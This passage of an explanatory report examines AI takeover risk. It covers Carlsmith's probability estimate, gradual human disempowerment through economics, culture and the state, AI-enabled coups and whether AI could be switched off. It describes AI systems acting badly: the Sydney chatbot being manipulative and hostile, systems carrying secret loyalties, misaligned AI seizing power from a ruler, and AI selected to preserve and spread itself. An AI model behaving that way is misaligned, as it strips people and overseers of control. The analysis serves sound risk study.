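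In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change didn't include new figures for the individual steps. AI has advanced a lot since then. Someone who now considered the first two steps certain and kept his original numbers for the rest would get about 10%. They might also raise some of the later estimates, because powerful systems that arrive early have more time to cause a catastrophe before 2070.

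### Is it a mistake to multiply?

The multiplication is valid if the conditional probabilities are right, but people may be bad at estimating them. Carlsmith discusses three problems.

People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone doubts that AI systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage because they think companies are careful. When they estimate the probability of the next step, they have to assume that this damage has occurred, which should also make them doubt that companies are careful. If they keep their old opinion of companies, their estimate will be too low.

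The number of steps can also affect the answer. If someone never feels sure enough to give any step more than 90%, the total can't exceed 53% with six steps or 28% with twelve. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and still got about 5%, but this was a weak test because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. Using fewer steps can also hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

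Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if some of these steps did not. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his estimate for such cases.

A panel of superforecasters, people with good records of predicting events, reviewed his argument in 2023. Multiplying their median answers for the six steps gives about 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole chain was 1%. Part of the difference may come from combining different people's answers, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's product. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat a product like this as precise.

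Other reviewers reached very different totals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes in the Alignment Newsletter that his own numbers gave 3%, though he later thought 4% was more accurate. Nate Soares, another safety researcher, calls 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He multiplies the probabilities of three steps, 85%, 95% and 95%, to get about 77%. He also thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If people had to succeed at six things in a row, each with a 90% chance, they would have only a 53% chance of surviving.

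The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did (80%, 90% and 58%). They thought people would very likely build these systems, and that making them safe would probably be much harder than making them attractive to use. But they gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people could stop a takeover after it had begun to do serious damage.

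## How could humans lose control without any seizure?

People who notice a takeover can try to stop it, and the superforecasters thought they would probably succeed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a way of losing control that might never alarm people. Companies, governments and individuals hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better. Each step can be legal, and every AI system can do what its owner asks, yet humans end up with too little influence to reverse the result.

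The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If AI does that work and thinking, the systems will need people less, and people's deliberate choices will carry less weight too.
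4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Harm in one system can spread to the others.
6. If enough of these systems drift away from human interests, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument that humans could lose control without any seizure rests largely on the idea that institutions serve people because they need people's work and spending. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. None of them has to care about her. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for work.

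Kulveit and colleagues say this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. That also makes the idea hard to test, and the historical evidence is mixed. Slave-owning societies needed their slaves and treated them terribly, while many retired people live well although nobody needs their work. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that dependence limits how badly a system can treat people before it collapses. A state that lets its farmers and soldiers starve will not last long, but it might if machines did the farming and fighting.

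### The economy

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into work that machines couldn't do. AI could eventually do that work too. Employers would then spend less on wages, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. AI systems would also make more spending decisions, such as which supplier a company uses. People could still organise boycotts and strikes, but these would do little harm to a company that needed neither their money nor their work.

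People will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests. A translator might first lose clients to another translator who uses AI to handle five times as many documents. Only later would the clients use AI without a translator.

Companies have reason to hand more work to AI because they are under pressure to decide quickly and to cut costs. Training a new employee takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety rules for staff, but not for software.

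Even the expectation of automation can speed it up. If medical students believe that AI will soon read X-rays, fewer will spend years learning to read them. Hospitals may then buy AI partly because they can't find enough radiologists. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*.

Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do everything. Anyone watching only wages would think AI was helping workers until shortly before the collapse.

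People might still live comfortably on investments or government payments, in which case they would be disempowered only relative to AI. Their disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or if companies stopped making goods for humans because other customers paid more. Food and housing could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

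### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they could become. If an idea did enough damage to the people who held it, they died out or lost to groups with better ideas. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, have almost disappeared.

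AI systems could weaken this limit by creating and passing on ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data for new models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a later model from another company, starts to behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

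This did little harm, and AI companies now adjust their models to prevent it. People also did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating. But the case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another without any developer intending it.

People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. A chatbot can offer more patience and attention than most friends can, and AI can cheaply make songs and stories to suit one person's taste. Once most people use AI to talk, learn and entertain themselves, anyone who refuses may be left out. People took decades to become wary of spam and social media, and AI could test new ways to persuade or addict them much faster than societies can learn to resist.

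Relative disempowerment might look like a golden age. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role and calls it the "entry point" of the process. It argues that a distorted culture produces bad politics, which produces bad economic rules, which speed up the adoption of AI and distort culture further. The evidence for this is thin. The paper asserts that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites a 2014 book chapter, which is too old to cover most of the period in question. The process could also start in the economy, since an employer can replace staff with AI to save money even if nobody's values have changed.

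*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe from *situational disempowerment*, which happens to individuals. Following a chatbot's advice disempowers someone in this second sense if the advice gives them a false picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. Otherwise, they may lose nothing by relying on it.

### The state

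Even a dictator needs people to run offices and carry guns. Kulveit and colleagues point out that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in public education, which helped both countries become democracies about two generations later. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because those states needed them. This is probably only part of the explanation, since moral campaigns such as the one against slavery also changed what states did.

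Governments could come to need people less for revenue, as some oil-rich states already do, and less for keeping order. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they also make coups harder. Duvenaud notes that if someone announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know to check whether it is true. The claimant would also have to win over many commanders. With an army of robots, he might need only the few people with administrator access.

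If AI systems wrote and interpreted laws, the laws might also become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand their own rights. Officials would struggle to review the systems' decisions without help from more AI.

Governments would have strong reasons to accept all this. A state that relied on slower human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals. AI systems that followed orders would not take bribes or build their own power. The early results might also be popular, with less crime, better services and politicians who used AI advisers to represent voters better.

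Elections could continue while humans lose control. Duvenaud expects voters to support politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, then find that the politicians can't keep that promise without putting the country at a disadvantage. The voters would then try again with someone else.

He also expects fights over government payments. If most people had no other income, each group would have to campaign for a larger share, and people without jobs would have plenty of time to protest. A government can tolerate a road blockade when most people have to be at work the next day. If 30% or 40% of the population could join in every day, it might instead restrict their freedoms.

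Wiblin pointed out some tension here, because people would be losing political power just as they became more effective activists. Duvenaud accepted that a crackdown on that activism would be the immediate cause of the loss. But a government facing so many protesters could instead give them what they wanted, particularly while its police and soldiers were still human.

### How a loss in one area reaches the others

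States regulate markets, and public opinion influences states, so if one of these fails, another might correct it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these connections can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence lawmakers and public attitudes. An industry that had replaced most of its workers could do the same to protect its profits.

Fixing one problem can leave people more vulnerable to another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to give everybody an income. People can afford food again, but they now depend on the government more than it depends on them. To hold it accountable, they might demand frequent referendums. AI-generated media would then have more influence over government decisions, because it could persuade the people voting on them. If the government regulated the media to prevent this, it would gain influence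 over what voters thought of it.

These connections can also help people. Workers' movements used strikes to win political rights, then used those rights to win better labour laws. For losses to spread faster than gains, something has to push all the systems in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues think incentives will do this, even if no one involved intends for humans to lose control. Companies want fewer limits on the AI they sell, states want an advantage over other states, and some people with AI partners want society to accept those relationships.

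### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made parts of this argument in 2019. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, he thought a sudden loss of power was unlikely. He expected AI to make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe when the measure differs from what they want. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano also warned that training might produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

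In 2021, Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, showed how the same thing might happen without any single AI system behaving badly. In his example, the *production web*, companies automate their work to go faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because the deals close sooner. In time they supply one another with everything they need. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, and the web becomes harmful. Critch later included the example in a survey of risks that he wrote with Russell.

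In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued from evolution that if AI systems vary and compete, those better at preserving and spreading themselves will become more common, even if nobody wants selfish AI. He thought this could lead to human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues go beyond these accounts by explaining why people have had influence so far. They also extend the argument to culture and the state, which people might otherwise use to restrain an automated economy.

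### A smaller share of a larger total

A simple calculation shows how people could grow richer while losing economic influence. Suppose humans start with 95% of the world's wealth, which grows at 4% a year after whatever they spend. Entities run by AI start with 5%, which grows at 8%. If total wealth starts at 100, the human share after *t* years is:

human share = (95 × 1.04ᵗ) ÷ (95 × 1.04ᵗ + 5 × 1.08ᵗ)

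| Years | Human wealth | AI-run wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 675 | 235 | 74% |
| 78 | about 2,020 | about 2,020 | 50% |
| 100 | 4,798 | 10,999 | 30% |

After a century, humans are about fifty times richer but own less than a third of all wealth. The first fifty years might not worry anyone much, since at the end of them humans still own about three-quarters of the total and have seven times as much as they started with. These are totals for all humans, so the average person would gain less if the population grew, and a few people might own most of the wealth.

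The example assumes that AI-run entities really own their wealth, that they keep earning higher returns for a century, and that nobody redistributes the gains. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result:

- If humans own the AI-run entities, all the wealth is still theirs.
- If humans can earn the same 8% by investing alongside AI, their share stays at 95%. Duvenaud thinks many people might not get the chance. He noted in 2025 that ordinary savers could not buy shares directly in AI companies such as Anthropic, which were still private.
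- If AI-run wealth grows at 5%, humans still hold 88% after a century.
- If a government takes 2% of AI-run wealth each year and gives it to humans, who save it, their share eventually levels off at a little over half.

A fairly small tax could therefore make a large difference. But people would need to retain enough political influence to keep collecting it, including from entities that eventually owned nearly half of everything.

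### Would obedient AI protect its owners?

Suppose researchers solved misalignment, so that every AI system did what its owner wanted and told the truth about the results. Owners who disliked those results could change their instructions. AI advisers could also forecast where society was heading and warn people in time. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this was the biggest reason for hope.

A warning helps only if people can act on it together. Duvenaud gives the example of short online videos. Viewers may regret watching them and producers may know they are making clickbait, but a producer who makes something better loses viewers to the others. Giving each producer an obedient AI system would not solve the problem, and might lead to more effective clickbait. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that could organise very effective protests against them.

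The blogger thezvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that competition would force owners to stop supervising their AI systems, so people would no longer make the decisions even though the systems never disobeyed. How quickly this happens must depend on how much money and time supervision takes, which he doesn't estimate. A company might survive for decades if checking its AI cost 1% of its revenue, but perhaps not if the checks doubled the time it took to fill an order.

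Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to conspire against humans. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom thezvi quotes, doubts that AI systems in different countries would do so, and thinks they would more likely keep one another in check. But they could restrain one another without protecting people, just as, in thezvi's comparison, a balance of power among humans does not keep monkeys alive or give them what they want.

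### Would humans remain the owners?

People could refuse to let AI systems own property or have legal rights. Shareholders today often know little about how their companies work but still receive the profits. If this continued, even a company with no human staff would make money for humans, who could spend it as they liked. Politicians could also easily win votes by promising to act if people went hungry while AI systems built things that nobody wanted. On this view, a few owners becoming extremely powerful is a more likely danger than humans as a whole losing control.

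Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth. As far as he understands, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He also doubts that a society could forever deny rights to AI systems more productive and persuasive than its human members.

AI systems might not need legal rights either. A human could remain the legal owner of property but let an AI system manage it because the owner did better that way. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could keep their formal authority after losing effective influence.

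One weakness of the comparison with the aristocracy is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats already had property rights and wanted to get rich, whereas obedient AI systems might have neither the rights nor the desire. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep even a small income from the machine economy forever, and Kulveit and colleagues do not describe in detail how shareholders would lose their wealth. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but much less reassuring for people who own no shares.

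### Could people be better off with less influence?

People might reasonably accept a 30% share of the world's wealth if it made them fifty times richer. Duvenaud himself expects cheap goods and excellent services to improve the average person's life at first, and thinks this could last a long time. He worries about what happens when the machine economy has doubled so many times that a basic resource such as land or energy becomes scarce.

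In the calculation, total wealth grows about 158-fold over the century. If land prices rose as much, humans with fifty times as much money could buy only about a third as much land as at the start. They could have far more of what factories and computers produce, but find it harder to afford a home or a farm.

Duvenaud imagines a family living contentedly on an acre of land while the rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He notes that property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need.

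Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so AI systems could leave people some of it without giving up much. Duvenaud asked who would guarantee this. People would be like monkeys in a forest near a growing city. The city's government can protect the forest, but if nobody governs the city and it spreads one house at a time, someone will always gain by clearing the next piece. So people could live well on a smaller share if some authority protected it. Duvenaud thinks this probably requires strong global coordination, which also frightens him because a bad arrangement might be permanent.

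### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out how people respond to changes they dislike, and that feedback in these scenarios always reinforces the danger while the public mostly looks on. This criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, although often to explain why these might fail.

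Workers have resisted new technology before, which is a reason to expect resistance to AI. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance because AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. People whose jobs depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it might form separate political blocs.

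Outcomes may also differ between countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's worker protections could soften the shock of job losses, while the Chinese government could use its tight control over the economy to limit how companies deploy AI. A global and permanent loss of influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, would have to happen despite these differences.

Resistance might even come before the technology, because fear of AI could provoke a response that prevents what people fear. In a bank run, fear has the opposite effect, since the bank fails when enough depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

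These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but they don't show that people would prevent it. The Luddites lost, and Britain's textile industry kept mechanising. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Differences between countries may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies could end up being the ones where people have the least influence.

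People would have the most power to resist early on, because a strike works best while the employer still needs the strikers. But AI might also be making most people richer at that point.

### Duvenaud's estimate

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He uses "doom" to mean that almost everything he values has been destroyed, which could include a future in which people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody runs. The figure covers every route to doom, including sudden takeovers, and he gave no separate number for gradual disempowerment.

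It rests mainly on a view about competition. He says every animal has had to evolve into something alien to its ancestors or die out, and that humans are in the same position by default. He thinks something more competitive will probably replace them, and that it will probably care about growth and nothing important. This is a general argument from evolution, and he does not calculate how quickly people would lose influence or how likely they are to coordinate against it.

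The estimate also depends heavily on what he counts as bad. If he counted flourishing competition among non-human minds as a good future, he would put the chance of doom at only 5–10%. The remaining danger would be a stable world power with the wrong values. So most of the 70–80% consists of futures that someone with different values might welcome, although few people would welcome a future in which they and their families died.

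Critch made a more specific estimate in 2024, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He gave a 50% chance that, after AI reaches human-level general ability, humanity will gradually cede control to it in a way that leads to extinction. He expected most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040.

In the future Duvenaud thinks most likely, people lose some of their influence gradually, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, and then lose the rest quickly in a coup or an AI takeover.

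## Which economic and institutional changes would make the loss irreversible?

In the past, people have often won back influence by withholding something their employers or rulers needed, such as work, taxes or obedience. If people gradually lost their influence and AI supplied these things instead, withholding them would achieve little. People could also try to give up AI, but they might fall behind those who kept it or no longer know how to manage without it. Each obstacle would make it harder, though not necessarily impossible, to regain influence.

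### What a strike could stop

In a simple economic model where workers earn 60% of income, roughly as they do in the United States, and where people and machines need each other to produce anything, output during a general strike would be:

output = normal output × (fraction of people still working)^0.6

Suppose instead that machines can do every job and workers earn only 5% of total income. Their work then adds to what the machines produce but isn't needed for it, so a strike by every worker would reduce total income by only 5%.

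| Workers on strike | Output lost if labour earns 60% and machines need people | Output lost if labour earns 5% and machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 34% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 4.5% |
| All | Everything | 5% |

Labour's share of income is only a rough guide to its bargaining power. Tanker drivers earn a tiny part of national income, but a country can run short of petrol within days if they stop work. Workers could earn just 5% of national income and still have great power if some of them did essential jobs that no machine could do.

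In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) expects AI to take over those jobs. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and policing. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing without more of it, as may be true of the arts, hospitality and judging court cases. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. AI must then end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task, because if a fixed number of people did such a task without AI, they would hold back the rest of the economy. The only work left entirely to humans would be supplementary, and a strike by the people doing it would not stop the economy.

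If all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's model reduces to:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human work)

A worker's wage equals the output of the computing power it would take to replace them. Wages therefore stop keeping pace with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

Restrepo gives rough figures for estimating how far away this might be. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and values human work at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second per person. For eight billion people to account for only 5% of the total, computing power would have to grow about 150,000-fold on the low estimate and 150 million-fold on the high one. If it doubled every year, that would take 17 or 27 years. But the operations in a brain are a crude stand-in for the computing power needed to do a job. If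 AI could do the job with less, the labour share would fall sooner.

Restrepo argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competing employers would have to pay them at least that much. Individual workers could still lose a lot when AI learned the last task that only they could do. The argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, the workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

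Workers could therefore earn more than they do today and have almost no bargaining power. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse now if half of us stopped working, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". In *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) commend him for defining AGI in economic terms and call his predictions striking. Restrepo predicts where an economy with abundant computing power would end up, but not when. He also leaves out unions and politics, so his model cannot show whether workers would use their power before they lost it.

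### Governments that don't need taxpayers

A government that got its revenue from AI companies instead of its people's earnings would have less reason to educate them, keep them healthy or run honest courts. Some writers call this an *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse* that seems to afflict many countries rich in oil or minerals. Most rich countries are far from this position. In 2022, all corporate taxes combined supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

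Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, and researchers disagree about what they show. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for the effects of oil. They used data back to 1800 and statistical methods that account for such differences, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to keep countries undemocratic.

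*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars), so data from most of those two centuries could reveal little. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 worth per person as oil producers, the other countries' rate was five times as high.

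Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most resource-reliant countries became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil made much more progress toward democracy, which studying oil states alone would not show.

Their case is more convincing because they used their opponents' data and the change came soon after governments began collecting the money. It isn't conclusive, since six of the eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960 are on the Persian Gulf, and other events in that region might explain part of the gap. Ross (2013) reviews the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, though he took part in the debate he is judging.

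This evidence mostly concerns whether dictatorships become democracies, so it gives less reason to think that an established democracy would collapse if AI companies began to pay most of its taxes. It does suggest that AI revenue could make a lost democracy harder to restore. Some oil states did become democratic after 1980, so restoring it could still be possible. But AI revenue might have a stronger effect than oil revenue, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil may run out.

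Oil seems to have helped dictators once the state, rather than foreign companies, collected the profits, which also creates a problem for anyone who wants to tax AI and share out the money. A state that took AI companies' profits to replace lost wages would become more like an oil state, but if the companies kept the profits, people would have to worry about the companies' power.

Oil states also show that people with little economic leverage can fare very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog,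 who make this comparison, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt. A ruler who could put down any revolt would no longer have that reason to provide welfare.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could let a small group seize or keep power without needing many people to obey:

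- A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems that were loyal to that person instead of to the law.
- Someone at an AI developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would carry with them into the army or the civil service.
- A few people could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, planning or designing weapons.

After such a coup, humanity would not have fully lost control over its future, because a few people would still shape the large outcomes. But billions of others would no longer have a say.

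Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the security forces change sides or the people at the top fall out. AI soldiers might never change sides, and could go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. That could produce *lock-in*, a state of affairs that can maintain itself for a very long time. Quarrels at the top would be harder to eliminate. Somebody has to inherit the authority to give orders, and if one set of passwords commanded the whole army, a rival could take control just by stealing them. But a palace coup might replace the ruler without giving anyone else more influence.

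The ruler might also lose control to the AI. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone using AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, so misaligned systems could very easily take power themselves. The same reader added that if the systems instead handed power to the person who had instructed them, that would be a sign that alignment was working. By that reasoning, a dictator who survived the coup would have more reason to trust his AI army, which would leave his subjects with less hope that it would fail him.

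These dangers depend on how people design the systems. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several parties. A drone that fired only when officials from separate institutions agreed would restore some of the protection that human soldiers give today. But it would also react more slowly, and an army facing a faster enemy might not accept that.

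### The cost of withdrawing alone

A country that regretted relying on AI could try to give it up. In the economy with a 5% labour share, a strike by every worker would cut output by 5%, but switching off all the AI would cut it by at least 95% in Restrepo's model, because people would go back to producing about what they did before AGI. A rival of the same size that kept its AI would then produce at least twenty times as much.

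The gap would probably widen, too. If the rival grew by 8% a year and the country without AI by 2%, the ratio between their economies would more than triple in twenty years.

Returning to the earlier level of output need not be a disaster in itself, since people live on it now. The country's main difficulty would be its neighbours, which could outspend it on weapons, buy up scarce resources and attract its most ambitious people. But North Korea's economy is a tiny fraction of South Korea's, and nobody has conquered it, because an attack would do too much damage to the attacker. A country with a strong enough deterrent might also survive without AI, though its citizens might live badly, as North Korea's do.

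If every country withdrew together, they would lose only output, because none would fall behind the others. But each would need to know that the others had really stopped. A government can make the same rule for every company in its country, so that none loses ground at home by keeping people in charge, but no authority can impose such a rule on every country.

Countries could also reserve certain jobs for people while using AI elsewhere. Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary, so a country might keep human judges without slowing its growth much. He lists policing and national security as bottlenecks, so keeping AI out of those would slow growth much more. Unfortunately, human police and soldiers may be the people whose ability to refuse orders matters most.

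A country would lose the least by giving up AI early, while AI contributes little to its economy. If AI contributed a tenth of output, giving it up might make the country about a tenth poorer.

### Skills that people stop practising

A country that gave up AI would need people who could do the work AI had been doing. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how people perform after losing AI help, in three randomised trials with 1,222 participants in the United States. Some worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, and others did so without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

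| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large difference in the first trial is partly suspect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weaker participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the results. The second trial removed this problem by testing everyone without AI at the start. The difference shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

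How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who had AI but didn't use it solved the most, 89%. The participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences may reflect the people as much as the way they used it. The groups had performed similarly on three easy fraction problems at the start, but those problems are a weak test of determination.

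The trials are good evidence that AI help can hurt people's performance immediately afterwards, but much weaker evidence that people lose skills, because a quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions. People without AI had just done a dozen problems themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they may have done better because they had more practice. Pay also didn't depend on the number of correct answers, so participants could skip problems without losing money. Someone trying to restore a city's electricity would have a better reason to persist.

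Each session lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and there was no follow-up. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last, or whether daily use would strengthen or weaken it. They worry that years of AI use could do damage that people notice only when it is hard to reverse. This is plausible, but a trial this short cannot test it.

Someone who is out of practice can usually relearn a skill, but recovery is harder for a society whose young people never learned it, because the people who could teach it eventually retire. Suppose careers last forty years, workers are spread evenly across them, and a profession stops recruiting. Half its members will remain after twenty years and none after forty. Recovery would be fairly easy for the first couple of decades and much slower once the last experts had gone. Textbooks would help, as would AI tutors if people still trusted them. Paying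 a small number of people to keep practising would be much cheaper than reviving the profession from nothing, as long as they did real work instead of supervising a machine.

### What people could settle beforehand

Restrepo suggests that governments could share the gains from AI by paying everyone an income, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose raising money through a surcharge that the seller would collect on each use of an AI model.

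Such payments would protect people's living standards but leave them dependent on a government that could later cancel the payments. Ownership is somewhat safer, since courts protect property and a government that seized one group's shares would alarm other owners. But people can sell their shares. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A shared fund that nobody could sell would avoid this, though whoever managed it would become powerful.

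Norway has such a fund, built from oil revenue and worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, so its success may be due more to its institutions than to the fund. Similarly, in 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015, resource wealth that was easy to capture was associated with a weaker ability to raise taxes, except where institutions limited what the executive could do. This is a reason to limit a government's power before it receives AI revenue.

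A constitution could require human judges, forbid any one person to command all of a country's AI weapons, or guarantee citizens a share of the income from computing power. But someone has to enforce these rules, and if the courts depend on an army that obeys only the president, the president can ignore them. The rules are more secure when several institutions each have money, computing power and some means of resisting the others.

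### Entrenched arrangements that people have undone

Until the 1970s, seven Western companies dominated the world oil industry. They owned or controlled the businesses that extracted oil in most exporting countries, as well as the shipping and marketing. Andersen and Ross describe how quickly this ended as demand for oil outgrew new discoveries and exporting countries began to act together through OPEC. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. The companies had money and powerful home governments, but they could not move the oil. Data centres are also hard to move, so governments might one day seize them in the same way. Nationalisation did not necessarily return influence to the public, since many of the governments that took over the oil became harder for their citizens to remove.

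In other cases, the people at the bottom could withhold something their rulers needed. South Africa's white rulers relied on Black workers, whose unions organised large strikes in the 1980s. The strikes helped to end apartheid, as did sanctions and the end of the Cold War. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. If AI did the work and the policing, strikes and marches like these would not have the same effect.

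People have sometimes gained power without forcing anyone to give it up. Swiss men voted against letting women vote in national elections in a 1959 referendum, then approved it in a second referendum in 1971. Women had no vote in either referendum and no army, and they won largely by changing men's minds. People without economic or military leverage could still try to persuade whoever controlled the AI. This would work only if those in charge were willing to listen and still able to hand power back.

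## Could people still switch AI systems off or take power back?

Persuading the people nominally in charge of an AI system won't help if they can no longer direct it. Someone would then have to stop the system. This is usually easy today because whoever operates an AI system can shut it down, and AI companies have paused some of their own systems after incidents.

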